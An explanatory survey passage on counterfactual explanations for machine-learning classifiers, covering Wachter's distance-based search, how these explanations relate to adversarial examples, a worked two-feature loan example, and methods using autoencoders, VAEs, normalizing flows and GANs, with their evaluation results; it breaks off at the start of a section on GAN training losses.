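# Counterfactual explanations from generative models, what fitting the model costs, and methods that do without one

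## What counterfactual explanations are and why realistic ones are hard to produce

A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input changed so that a classifier assigns it to a different, chosen class. It shows what would have needed to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought the idea into machine learning with the example of a loan. A bank's software refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant now knows what income to aim for, and has grounds to contest the decision if the bank had the income wrong, without needing to know how the classifier works internally.

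The advice is of little use if no real person could match it. An income of £45,000 is ordinary, but a search whose only requirement is a different decision can also return a combination of income, age and debts that no applicant has ever had. For images, it usually adds a faint pattern of noise. Many methods therefore fit an auxiliary generative model ("generator" for short) to the data, which either produces the counterfactual or is used to check whether it looks real. Somebody has to train, tune and maintain the generator, so other methods are designed to work without one.

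### The search for a nearby input

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f_w(x′) the classifier's output for the candidate, and y′ the output for the target class, which the counterfactual is meant to reach. The search adjusts x′ and holds the classifier's weights w fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts w to fit the data.

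The squared term is a classification loss, which falls to zero when the classifier gives the target output. The factor λ sets how heavily a miss counts. In practice Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ and solve again, until the output is close enough to the target. The remaining term keeps the candidate near the original:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance of the records from that feature's median. Dividing by it puts income in pounds and age in years on a comparable scale, and a few extreme records hardly affect it. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them as Euclidean distance does, tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The search can get stuck in a poor local solution, so it is run from several random starting points and the best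 result is kept. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

The counterfactual depends heavily on how its distance from the original input is measured. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. A search then looked for the closest inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. When race was restricted to those two values, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation brought the grades back into the normal range.

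Most later methods keep this structure. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as a loss on the classifier's output plus a weighted penalty on the counterfactual. Much of the literature proposes different forms of this penalty.

### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a tiny, meaningless change to an input that flips the classifier's decision. An attacker looks for the input x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the target class. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, compare this problem with Wachter's. The two are very similar, except that the attack imposes the target class as a strict condition and Wachter's search uses a penalty.

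Wachter and colleagues had themselves noticed that counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and they called its result "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that a counterfactual has to come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input. They left the problem of ensuring this for natural images to later research.

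Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, examined how closely counterfactual methods resemble adversarial attacks. They proved that, for a linear score, Wachter's method and DeepFool return the same point under suitable settings. On income and bail data, they compared which features each method changed most for each input, and found average rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00 for counterfactual methods and attacks of the same family. The similarity extends to methods with generators, because a counterfactual method and an attack that search through the same generator have the same objective. Adding a generator therefore changes where a method searches, but does not by itself make an attack an explanation.

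Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two problems formally equivalent. Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, distinguish them by aim, since an attacker wants a change that nobody notices and rarely cares whether the result resembles real data. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, finds aims too loose a basis for a definition and proposes misclassification instead, so that an adversarial example must be an input that the classifier gets wrong. If an image classifier were never wrong, changing a 3 until it became a 9 would still give a counterfactual, but no adversarial example would exist.

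This argument seems sound as a matter of definition, but it is hard to apply to loans, where nobody can look up whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) uses a criterion that is easier to estimate. It defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples as points within a distance δ of the original that receive the target class, and separates them by their probability density under the real data distribution, which is at least ε for a counterfactual and at most ε for an adversarial example.

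The two criteria can conflict. Freiesleben describes an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The altered record is realistic, so by density it counts as a counterfactual, yet her ability to repay has not changed and the approval may well be a mistake. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), a paper on graph data, describes the same problem more generally, noting that a change can stay among realistic inputs, flip the classifier and still exploit a meaningless local quirk. For images, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) therefore tests counterfactuals on a retrained surrogate model and reports the share that also flip the surrogate's prediction. This test filters out accidents of a single training run, but it would also discard a counterfactual that correctly exposed a flaw specific to the classifier in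 use, which the person asking for an explanation might want to see.

### A loan example with two features

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income a and savings b, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between them is 0.9, so people who earn more nearly always save more. The score is 2a − b, and the bank approves applicants who score at least 0. (Fitted models can produce a negative weight like the one on savings when two features carry almost the same information.) An applicant at (−1, −1), one standard deviation below average on both, scores −1 and is refused.

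For a linear score, the step to the nearest point on the boundary is −f(x)/‖∇f‖² times the gradient ∇f, which is the step DeepFool takes. The gradient is (2, −1) and its squared length is 5, so the step is (0.4, −0.2). The counterfactual is (−0.6, −1.2), at a distance of 0.45. The applicant would reach the boundary by earning somewhat more and saving less.

That advice goes against the correlation in the data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data relative to the data's spread in that direction, so a step against the correlation counts for more than an equally long step along it. With a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance is (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

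| Point (a, b) | Score | Distance from applicant | Squared Mahalanobis distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Nearest boundary point (−0.6, −1.2) | 0 | 0.45 | 2.65 |
| Change in income only (−0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.84 |
| Boundary along a = b (0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Nearest point with a score of 1 (−0.2, −1.4) | 1 | 0.89 | 7.87 |

The nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance is a less typical customer than the applicant. If income and savings rise together along the line a = b, the applicant reaches the boundary at (0, 0), which is about three times as far away but at the exact centre of the data. Minimising Wachter's distance, with equal deviations for the two features, would change only income. The result is less unusual than the Euclidean counterfactual but still further from the bulk of applicants than the original applicant.

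The effect is mild at the boundary. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 27 per cent of applicants lie farther from the centre than (−0.6, −1.2), so such applicants exist. The effect grows quickly when the counterfactual has to be well past the boundary. For a score of 1, the nearest point is (−0.2, −1.4), and only about 2 per cent of applicants lie farther out.

A single correlation was enough here to tell an ordinary counterfactual from an odd one. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard image collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and correlations between pairs of pixels are little help in identifying which arrangements form a digit. Freiesleben explains that the plain search fails in such spaces because real images fill a tiny part of the space and the classes lie far apart, yet the classifier still assigns one of a few labels to everything in between. The closest input with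 a different label is therefore probably in a region where the classifier has had no training and is unreliable.

### Models that describe the data

Generative models describe the relationships between features more fully than correlations can. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, consider them mainly useful for images and time series, where a single feature, such as one pixel, means nothing to a reader.

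An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. The space of possible lists is called the latent space. An autoencoder trained on real data learns to rebuild similar inputs accurately, so a large error suggests that an input is unlike the training data.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over latent points, and training keeps these distributions close to a simple one, usually a normal distribution. Drawing a point from the simple distribution and decoding it gives a new input. Schut and colleagues note that VAEs tend to produce blurry images, so counterfactuals generated by a VAE tend to be blurry too.

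In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into artificial inputs while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The name has nothing to do with adversarial examples. GANs can produce high-quality images, but Kirilenko and colleagues list unstable training and mode collapse among their faults. In mode collapse, the network produces only a few kinds of image.

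A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible transformations between the data and a simple distribution. Because each step is reversible, the flow gives an exact probability density for any input, which makes it convenient for checking whether a counterfactual looks real.

A diffusion model is a network trained to undo noise that is added to real data in many small steps. To produce a counterfactual, one adds noise to the original input, then removes it with the model, using the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising towards the target class.

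### How researchers measure quality

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it the target class, and the flip rate is the share of attempts that produce a valid one. Proximity is how little the counterfactual differs from the original input. Both validity and proximity are easy to compute, and an adversarial example, which only adds a noise pattern to the input, scores well on both.

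Plausibility, which some papers call realism, is how much the counterfactual resembles real data of the target class. Faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the classifier has learned about the data. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines a plausible counterfactual as a draw from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y⁺, and a faithful one as a draw from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution implied by the classifier's parameters θ. The two distributions nearly coincide if the classifier has learned the data well. If it has not, a counterfactual cannot fully satisfy both definitions.

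An example with an MNIST classifier illustrates the gap. The goal was to change an image of a 9 so that the classifier would read it as a 7. Wachter's search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original, while a search through a VAE's latent space returned one that looked much more like a 7. The classifier was highly confident that both were 7s, so they can't be ranked by validity. The VAE's image is more plausible, but it depends on the VAE as well as the classifier, so it may not be faithful to the classifier.

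Plausibility is hard to measure because the true data distribution is unknown. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, fits a normalizing flow to each class and reports the counterfactual's log-likelihood under it. This evaluation therefore requires a generative model even when the method being tested does not. The average distance from the counterfactual to its nearest neighbours in the training data is a measure that takes less computation.

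It is also unclear how well such measures reflect users' judgments of the explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard measures, including proximity and closeness to the training data, with 167 participants' ratings of 85 counterfactuals from three tabular datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining measures did not reliably predict the ratings any better. A moderate link is still possible, because the study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, enough to reliably detect only strong correlations, and all the counterfactuals came from one method. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a small gain on one of these measures is a gain for the user.

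### The dispute over generators

Schut and colleagues object that generators "incur engineering overhead", since someone must implement, train and maintain a second model. This overhead is part of the computing time and human work that go into a model before it yields its first explanation. Schut and colleagues also object that generators may not suit complex datasets. A generator that describes the data badly passes its errors on to the counterfactual. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues add that the generator, rather than the classifier, learns what realistic inputs look like, which affects what the explanation describes.

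On the other side stands the need for some account of what real data look like. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a search for validity, closeness and few changes often ends nearer to an adversarial example than to a meaningful explanation. Schut and colleagues accept the need as well, and state it through Bayes' rule:

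$$p(x' \mid y') \propto p(y' \mid x')\, p(x')$$

The left side is the plausibility of the counterfactual for the target class y′. An ordinary classifier already estimates p(y′ | x′), the probability of the class given the input. Its output doesn't directly estimate the other factor, p(x′), which is how likely the input is to occur.

Researchers disagree about where the unknown distribution p(x′) should come from. Vaeth and colleagues replace it with one that a generator has learned, and draw their counterfactuals from that. Schut and colleagues infer it from the classifier's uncertainty, so they need a classifier that can estimate its uncertainty. They used a group of networks for this, which takes more computation to train and run than a single network.

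## Autoencoders that judge a counterfactual or define where to search for it

Counterfactual methods use autoencoders in two ways. Some search the input space and add the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss, which penalizes candidates unlike the training data. Others search the latent space, so every candidate is an output of the decoder. The difference matters when the autoencoder fits the data poorly, because other terms in the loss can outweigh the reconstruction penalty, but a latent-space search can never return an input the decoder cannot produce.

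### Reconstruction error as a penalty

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, proposed the contrastive explanations method. Given an image of a 4, it looks for the smallest addition of ink that would change the classifier's prediction, such as a horizontal line that turns the 4 into a 9. They call this addition a pertinent negative, because its absence is part of why the image is classified as a 4. The original image plus the addition is a counterfactual, although the search, not the user, determines its class.

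If x₀ is the original input and δ the change, the method solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\, f_\kappa(x_0, \delta) + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x_0 + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x_0 + \delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The term f_κ is the classifier's score for the original class minus its highest score for any other class. It stops falling once another class leads by κ, so making the classifier more confident than that doesn't reduce it further. The term weighted by β keeps most features unchanged, as in Wachter's distance, and the squared term discourages large changes. In the last term, AE(x₀ + δ) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the candidate, and γ sets the penalty for a bad reconstruction.

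This makes four terms and four numbers to choose: c, β, γ and κ. Dhurandhar and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 100. They did not fix c, so for each explanation they ran nine searches of 1,000 steps, starting with c at 0.1 and multiplying it by ten whenever a search failed to change the class.

The loan example shows what γ does. Suppose an autoencoder has learned only that income and savings rise together. Its encoder averages the two features into a single number z, and its decoder maps z to the applicant (z, z). The autoencoder encodes the nearest boundary point, (−0.6, −1.2), as −0.9 and reconstructs it as (−0.9, −0.9). Each feature is off by 0.3, so the reconstruction error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the search minimises the squared distance plus γ times this error, the best point on the boundary has an income of −6/(10 + γ) and savings of twice that.

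| γ | Counterfactual (a, b) | Distance from applicant | Reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.60, −1.20) | 0.45 | 0.18 | 2.65 |
| 10 | (−0.30, −0.60) | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.66 |
| 100 | (−0.05, −0.11) | 1.30 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The bank can therefore get almost any answer between the nearest counterfactual and the average customer by changing γ, and neither the data nor the classifier determines which value is right.

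Dhurandhar and colleagues show examples for handwritten digits with and without the autoencoder, but report no measurement of the difference. The added strokes are thicker and easier to read with it. They left the autoencoder out for their two other datasets. One was brain scans from 293 people, too few to train an autoencoder on data with so many features. The other was invoices that a company had rated for fraud risk. They considered every permitted combination of feature values in the invoices reasonable, so an autoencoder would have had little to add. Experts accepted about 95 per cent of the pertinent negatives for a sample of 45 invoices.

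### A pull towards the target class

A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a counterfactual is plausible if the autoencoder was trained on all classes together. Such an autoencoder reconstructs any digit well, including a 5 that the classifier labels a 3 after a few pixels are changed. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show a counterfactual of this kind, which the autoencoder reconstructs as a clear 5. They also describe a model that values a house above £500,000 as soon as it has more bedrooms, even though it still has the floor area of a cheaper house. The altered house is fairly close to houses in general, but unlike those that sell for more than £500,000.

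Their method adds a term that depends on the class:

$$L = c\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta L_1 + L_2 + L_{\text{AE}} + \theta \lVert \mathrm{ENC}(x_0 + \delta) - \mathrm{proto}_j \rVert_2^2$$

The first four terms are those of the contrastive method, with γ included in L_AE. ENC is the encoder, and proto_j is the prototype of class j, a typical point of that class in latent space. To compute the prototypes, Van Looveren and Klaise label a sample of the training data with the classifier and then encode it. For each class, they average the K codes closest to the code of the original input. The search moves toward the nearest prototype of another class.

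The loss now has five terms and six numbers to choose: the weights c, β, γ and θ, plus κ and K. But the search needs less tuning for each input. Without the prototype, most of the time went into finding a workable c, since too small a value leaves the image unchanged and too large a value changes too much of it.

Van Looveren and Klaise tested six combinations of the terms on MNIST, with 1,500 counterfactuals for each. To measure plausibility, they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit, then divided the reconstruction error of the target digit's autoencoder by that of the original digit's. A lower ratio means the counterfactual looks more like its new class.

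| Terms in the loss | Seconds | Gradient steps | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and distance | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Class, distance, reconstruction | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Class, distance, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Class, distance, reconstruction, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Distance, prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 |
| Distance, reconstruction, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 |

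The prototype accounts for most of the improvement. Once it is in the loss, adding the reconstruction error makes the ratio slightly worse. Even the best average ratio is above 1, so although the counterfactuals have moved towards the target class, the autoencoder for the original digit still tends to rebuild them slightly better than the one for the new digit.

Dropping the class term also makes the method practical when only the classifier's outputs are available. Estimating a gradient from outputs takes two calls per pixel, or 1,568 calls for each step on an MNIST image. A hundred steps took 55 seconds with the class term, and about half a second with the prototype in its place. However, the method then uses the classifier only to label the sample and to detect when the decision has changed. The encoder determines the direction of the change, so the explanation depends less on what the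 classifier responds to.

Van Looveren and Klaise also describe a variant for tables that needs no autoencoder. Its prototype is a real record, the k-th nearest one in another class, found with a search tree. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 records and 30 features, this cut the search time from 2.68 seconds to 0.35 and the error ratio from 2.07 to 0.94. At least on this small table, real records could replace the encoder.

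### Following the gradient through latent space

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, search the latent space directly. Their method, REVISE, first trains a generator on the data that trained the classifier, usually a VAE. With G as the decoder and y′ as the target class, it then minimises

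$$\min_{z}\; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

The loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target, and d is the distance from the original input. The search starts at the code of the original input. Each step decodes the current z, passes the result to the classifier, and moves z along the gradient computed through both the classifier and the decoder. The search stops when the classifier assigns the decoded input to the target class. This objective is simpler than the contrastive one because it has two terms and a single weight λ, which Joshi and colleagues choose by cross-validation, and most of the modelling decisions are now in the generator.

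In the loan example, every candidate has the form (z, z), so its score is 2z − z = z. The search starts at z = −1 and ends at z = 0, which gives the counterfactual (0, 0) at a distance of 1.41. The counterfactual found with the penalty approaches the same point as γ grows without limit.

A smaller change would have been realistic too. The point (−0.4, −0.8) also has a score of 0 and is only 0.63 away. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is 1.18, close to the applicant's own 1.05, so such customers are common. The latent search misses this point because the decoder has a single latent dimension and can only produce points where a = b. The extra distance comes from the crude generator, and the applicant could not tell this from the explanation.

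In one example, Joshi and colleagues trained a VAE designed for mixed feature types on a dataset of credit card defaults. They generated a counterfactual for a client who a neural network predicted would default. The counterfactual had a latest bill of about 2,060 and a highest bill over the past six months of about 1,549, which is impossible if the latest bill falls within those months. It also lowered the latest payment from 80 to 0, which is odd advice for someone trying to avoid default. An older method for linear classifiers changed fewer features, but it raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010.

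A VAE learns which values tend to occur together, but its training does not guarantee that its outputs satisfy logical rules such as "the maximum is at least as large as the latest value." Joshi and colleagues note that one could avoid violating such rules by searching the input space, where they are easy to impose, instead of the latent space, and using the generator only as a penalty.

### Sampling in growing shells

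REVISE needs the classifier's gradient, which a decision tree, for example, cannot supply. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, replace the gradient with random sampling. Their method, C-CHVAE, looks for the smallest change to the latent code that changes the class. It divides the features into free ones and fixed ones, such as age, and trains a VAE to generate the free features given the fixed ones. The search then proceeds as follows:

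1. Encode the original input as ẑ, note the classifier's decision, and record the smallest and largest codes in the training data. Set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw a set number of codes at random from the shell around ẑ that lies between the distances r and r + Δr.
3. Decode each code into free features, combine them with the person's own fixed features, and ask the classifier for its decision.
4. If any decision differs from the original one, return the counterfactual whose code is closest to ẑ.
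5. If none does, increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.
6. If the sampled codes leave the range of the training codes before the decision changes, stop and report that no counterfactual consistent with the data exists.

The last step is unusual, since a plain search nearly always returns something. Suppose that the bank approved only applicants with a score of at least 4, and that the training codes ran from −3 to 3. Each decoded applicant's score equals its code z, so C-CHVAE would return no counterfactual. A search for the nearest input would return (1, −2), an applicant with above-average income and savings two standard deviations below average. With a correlation of 0.9, practically no such customer exists. Returning nothing would be less misleading here, but that result also depends on the decoder, which cannot produce a real applicant at (2.5, 1), whose score is 4.

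C-CHVAE needs no measure of distance between inputs, which is convenient for features like occupation, and its search has only two settings, the shell width and the number of samples. But a fixed number of samples covers a shell more thinly as the number of latent dimensions increases, so the method works best with a small latent space. The generator takes more preparation, because someone has to choose a probability distribution for every feature. For *Give Me Some Credit*, a dataset of borrowers, Pawelczyk and colleagues used log-normal distributions for monthly income, debt ratio and use of credit lines, and Poisson distributions for counts such as late payments.

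They compared C-CHVAE with three methods that train no generator, on *Give Me Some Credit* and on a dataset of home equity loans. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were less often outliers, by up to 20 percentage points on *Give Me Some Credit*, and more often connected to correctly classified records through a chain of short steps. They also required larger changes, measured by how many percentiles each feature had to move. On *Give Me Some Credit*, both the total change and the largest single shift were larger, and on the home equity data the largest shift tended to be larger. This is the same trade between proximity and plausibility as in the loan example, though we can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra distance comes from the data and how much from the decoder.

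### The same search for uncertainty

A latent search can serve goals other than a different class. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, ask what would have to change in an input for a classifier to become sure of its decision. Their method, CLUE, follows the gradient through a VAE's latent space as REVISE does, but it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(y \mid G(z)\big) + d\big(G(z), x_0\big)$$

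where 𝓗 is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded input. An unclear digit might come back with its lower half redrawn, which points to the strokes that had caused the doubt. The predicted class may stay the same, so the result is not necessarily a counterfactual in the usual sense. CLUE also requires a classifier with a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, and Antorán and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their weights instead of single values.

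They knew such a search might exploit a weakness in the classifier instead of resolving the uncertainty. To test for this, they trained another generator on real data and treated it as the true source of the data. They trained both the classifier and the VAE on artificial records drawn from it, then checked whether the explanations also reduced the uncertainty under that generator, which a change that merely fooled the classifier would not do.

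### Blur and reconstruction error

VAE images are blurry because many sharp images are compatible with the same latent code, and a decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by returning something close to their average. In tabular data, the same effect produces a record with every value slightly off. The decoded input therefore differs from the original before the search has changed anything, and the reader of the explanation sees the decoder's errors mixed with the changes made by the search.

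When CLUE displays results for tabular data, it highlights a continuous feature only if its value has moved by at least 15 percentile points. This hides most of the reconstruction noise, but it would also hide a real change of ten points, which might be the one that mattered.

### Rounding and categorical features

Classifiers usually receive a categorical feature as a row of zeros with a single one, so "married" might be (1, 0, 0) and "single" (0, 1, 0). A small gradient step could turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0.2, 0), which is not a marital status, so many implementations round the result after each step. Rounding restores (1, 0, 0), while a numerical feature such as income keeps its small increase. After a few hundred steps, income may have changed a great deal and marital status not at all, even if the classifier relies heavily on marital status. A reader would wrongly conclude that only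 income mattered.

Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024), in *TABCF*, designed a VAE to avoid this. It converts each feature into a vector and uses transformers, the architecture behind language models, to learn how the features depend on one another. For categorical features the decoder applies the Gumbel-Softmax function:

$$\text{gumbel}(x_i) = \frac{\exp\big((\log x_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log x_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

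Here x_i is the decoder's value for category i, g_i is random noise, and τ controls how close the result is to selecting a single category. The classifier receives a single category, but the gradient passes through the soft values. A step too small to change the category still moves the latent code, and the next step continues from there.

Panagiotou and colleagues compared TABCF with Wachter's method, REVISE, C-CHVAE and DiCE, a method that searches among the inputs for several different counterfactuals. They used 1,000 test records from each of five datasets on lending, bank marketing and income. The averages were:

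| Method | Valid | Categorical features changed | Numerical features changed | Distance in numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 92% | none | 100% | 4.18 |
| DiCE | 93% | 18% | 85% | 2.12 |
| REVISE | 54% | 25% | 98% | 2.44 |
| C-CHVAE | 97% | 29% | 100% | 0.43 |
| TABCF | 99% | 27% | 83% | 1.17 |

On average, TABCF succeeded most often and changed the fewest numerical features, but C-CHVAE changed slightly more categorical features and made much smaller numerical changes. The clearest evidence that TABCF makes more use of categorical features comes from the *Adult* dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. TABCF changed 33 per cent of the categorical features and 54 per cent of the numerical ones, while REVISE changed 19 and 99 per cent. Education and occupation visibly influenced the classifier, so a method that mostly changes capital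 gains gives a distorted picture of it.

Panagiotou and colleagues trace the steps lost to rounding in a run of DiCE and assume that rounding explains the pattern in other methods. That explanation fits C-CHVAE poorly, because C-CHVAE draws new samples in every round and has no accumulated progress to lose. It may instead change every numerical feature because a decoder rarely reproduces a continuous value exactly, and the measure counts any difference as a change.

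### Giving the latent space a structure

The table also shows that REVISE found a valid counterfactual for only 54 per cent of the records, and for 13 per cent on *Give Me Some Credit*. An ordinary VAE learns without class labels, so no region of its latent space belongs to the target class. A gradient search therefore has only the classifier's output to guide it, and may stop where that output hardly varies.

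*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) arranges the latent space by class in advance. A Gaussian mixture is a distribution with several normal components, each with its own centre. The paper's VAE has a separate set of components for each class, five in the main experiments, and training moves their centres to typical positions among that class's records. The labels are the classifier's predictions rather than the true classes, so that the latent space reflects how the classifier divides the data.

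The search, called LAPACE, needs no gradient. It encodes the input as z_x and draws a straight line to each centre z_c of the target class:

$$z_\tau = (1 - \tau)\, z_x + \tau\, z_c, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

It then decodes points along each line and runs the classifier on them. The first point with the target class is the counterfactual closest to the original along that line, and later points are usually more typical of the class. If the classifier assigns the decoded centre to the target class, every line contains a valid counterfactual. Jiang and colleagues tested random forests and neural networks on four datasets (credit, wine quality, income and reoffending), and every decoded centre was assigned to its target class. They recommend repeating the check for each newly trained VAE, because a low training loss does not guarantee this result.

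On the same datasets, LAPACE gave the most plausible counterfactuals of the six methods compared, judged by how isolated a point is relative to its neighbours. Methods based on real records stayed closer to the original input. At the far end of each line, LAPACE is perfectly stable, meaning that small changes to the input do not alter the counterfactual. However, every refused applicant then receives the same five model customers, so the explanation contains no information about the applicant's own case. The first valid point on the line is more informative about that case.

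Categorical features remain a weakness. To test how well the VAE had captured the data, Jiang and colleagues trained new random forests on artificial records from it and compared them with forests trained on real records. Accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on the two purely numerical datasets, but by about 13 on *Adult*, where seven of the thirteen features are categorical. Rounding no longer cancels the progress of a search, but the decoder still rounds each of the zeros and ones separately, so it can still produce an impossible record, such as a person with two occupations or none.

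The design also ties the VAE to one classifier, because the VAE learns from that classifier's predicted labels. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a separate VAE for every combination of dataset and classifier. A bank that retrained its classifier would need to retrain the VAE too, or keep using one based on the old classifier's decisions.

### Measuring density with normalizing flows

An autoencoder tells a search where realistic inputs are, but not how common they are. Normalizing flows provide that number. If f₁ to f_K are the flow's steps from a normally distributed z to the input x, the log density for class y is

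$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(z) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}} \right|$$

The determinant measures how much a step stretches the space around a point. If a step doubles every value of a single feature, the same records spread over twice the range and the density halves. Subtracting the logarithms accounts for all the stretching between z and x.

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, use this density as a threshold for tabular data. Their method, PPCEF, searches among the inputs and minimises

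$$d(x_0, x') + \lambda \Big[ \max\big(0.5 + \epsilon - p(y' \mid x'),\, 0\big) + \max\big(\delta - p(x' \mid y'),\, 0\big) \Big]$$

The first bracketed term becomes zero once the classifier gives the target class a probability just above one half. The second becomes zero once the flow's density for the target class reaches δ, which Wielopolski and colleagues set to the median density of the training data. With a large λ, the search first satisfies both conditions and then minimises distance alone. The threshold δ has a clear meaning, unlike the γ of the contrastive method, because it requires the counterfactual to be at least as typical as the median training record.

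For the loan data, the median corresponds to a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.39. The nearest approved applicant who meets this condition is at about (−0.43, −0.87), a distance of 0.58 from the original. The plain search stopped at a distance of 0.45 with an unusual customer, and the latent search stopped at 1.41. With an accurate density, the realistic answer requires only slightly more change than the nearest one. The Mahalanobis distance already describes two correlated features, so this example doesn't require a flow, but the same calculation applies to data with no such simple formula.

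Images are harder, because a flow trained directly on pixels may learn how neighbouring pixels vary together but little about what the image shows. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, therefore train an autoencoder first and fit the flow to its latent codes. Their method, PLACE, follows the gradient through latent space using a loss with four weighted terms: the classifier's decision, the distance from the original code, the negative log density under the flow, and LPIPS, which measures the visual difference between two images by comparing their features in a trained neural network. The density term has no threshold, so it keeps pulling the code towards the densest part of the target class even when the image is already ordinary.

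Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with REVISE and with CLARITY, which trains a group of classifiers in the latent space to give the search a smoother gradient. All three always reached the target class. On MNIST, PLACE's counterfactuals had a higher average log density, at −120.7, than those from REVISE (−135.7) and CLARITY (−134.1). But they were further from the originals, at 16.0 against 13.8 for REVISE, and PLACE took about 25 times as long.

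The results are less favourable to the density term on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to change whether a face was smiling. REVISE, which has no such term, reached a log density of −1,909, slightly better than PLACE's −1,951, but its images were far worse, with an LPIPS of 0.95 against PLACE's 0.21. FID, which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better images, was 443 for REVISE and 124 for PLACE. CLARITY had the lowest density of the three but the best FID, at 105.

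A high density in latent space therefore did not guarantee a realistic face, because the flow scores the latent code rather than the decoded image. PLACE's advantage in LPIPS is also less surprising, since its loss includes LPIPS.

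## GANs trained to output the counterfactual directly

The searches described so far start from scratch for every input. An amortised generator is instead trained once to turn inputs into counterfactuals, and then produces each one in a single pass, often within milliseconds. Many of these generators are GANs, in which the discriminator replaces the reconstruction error or density used in the searches.

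### The training loss

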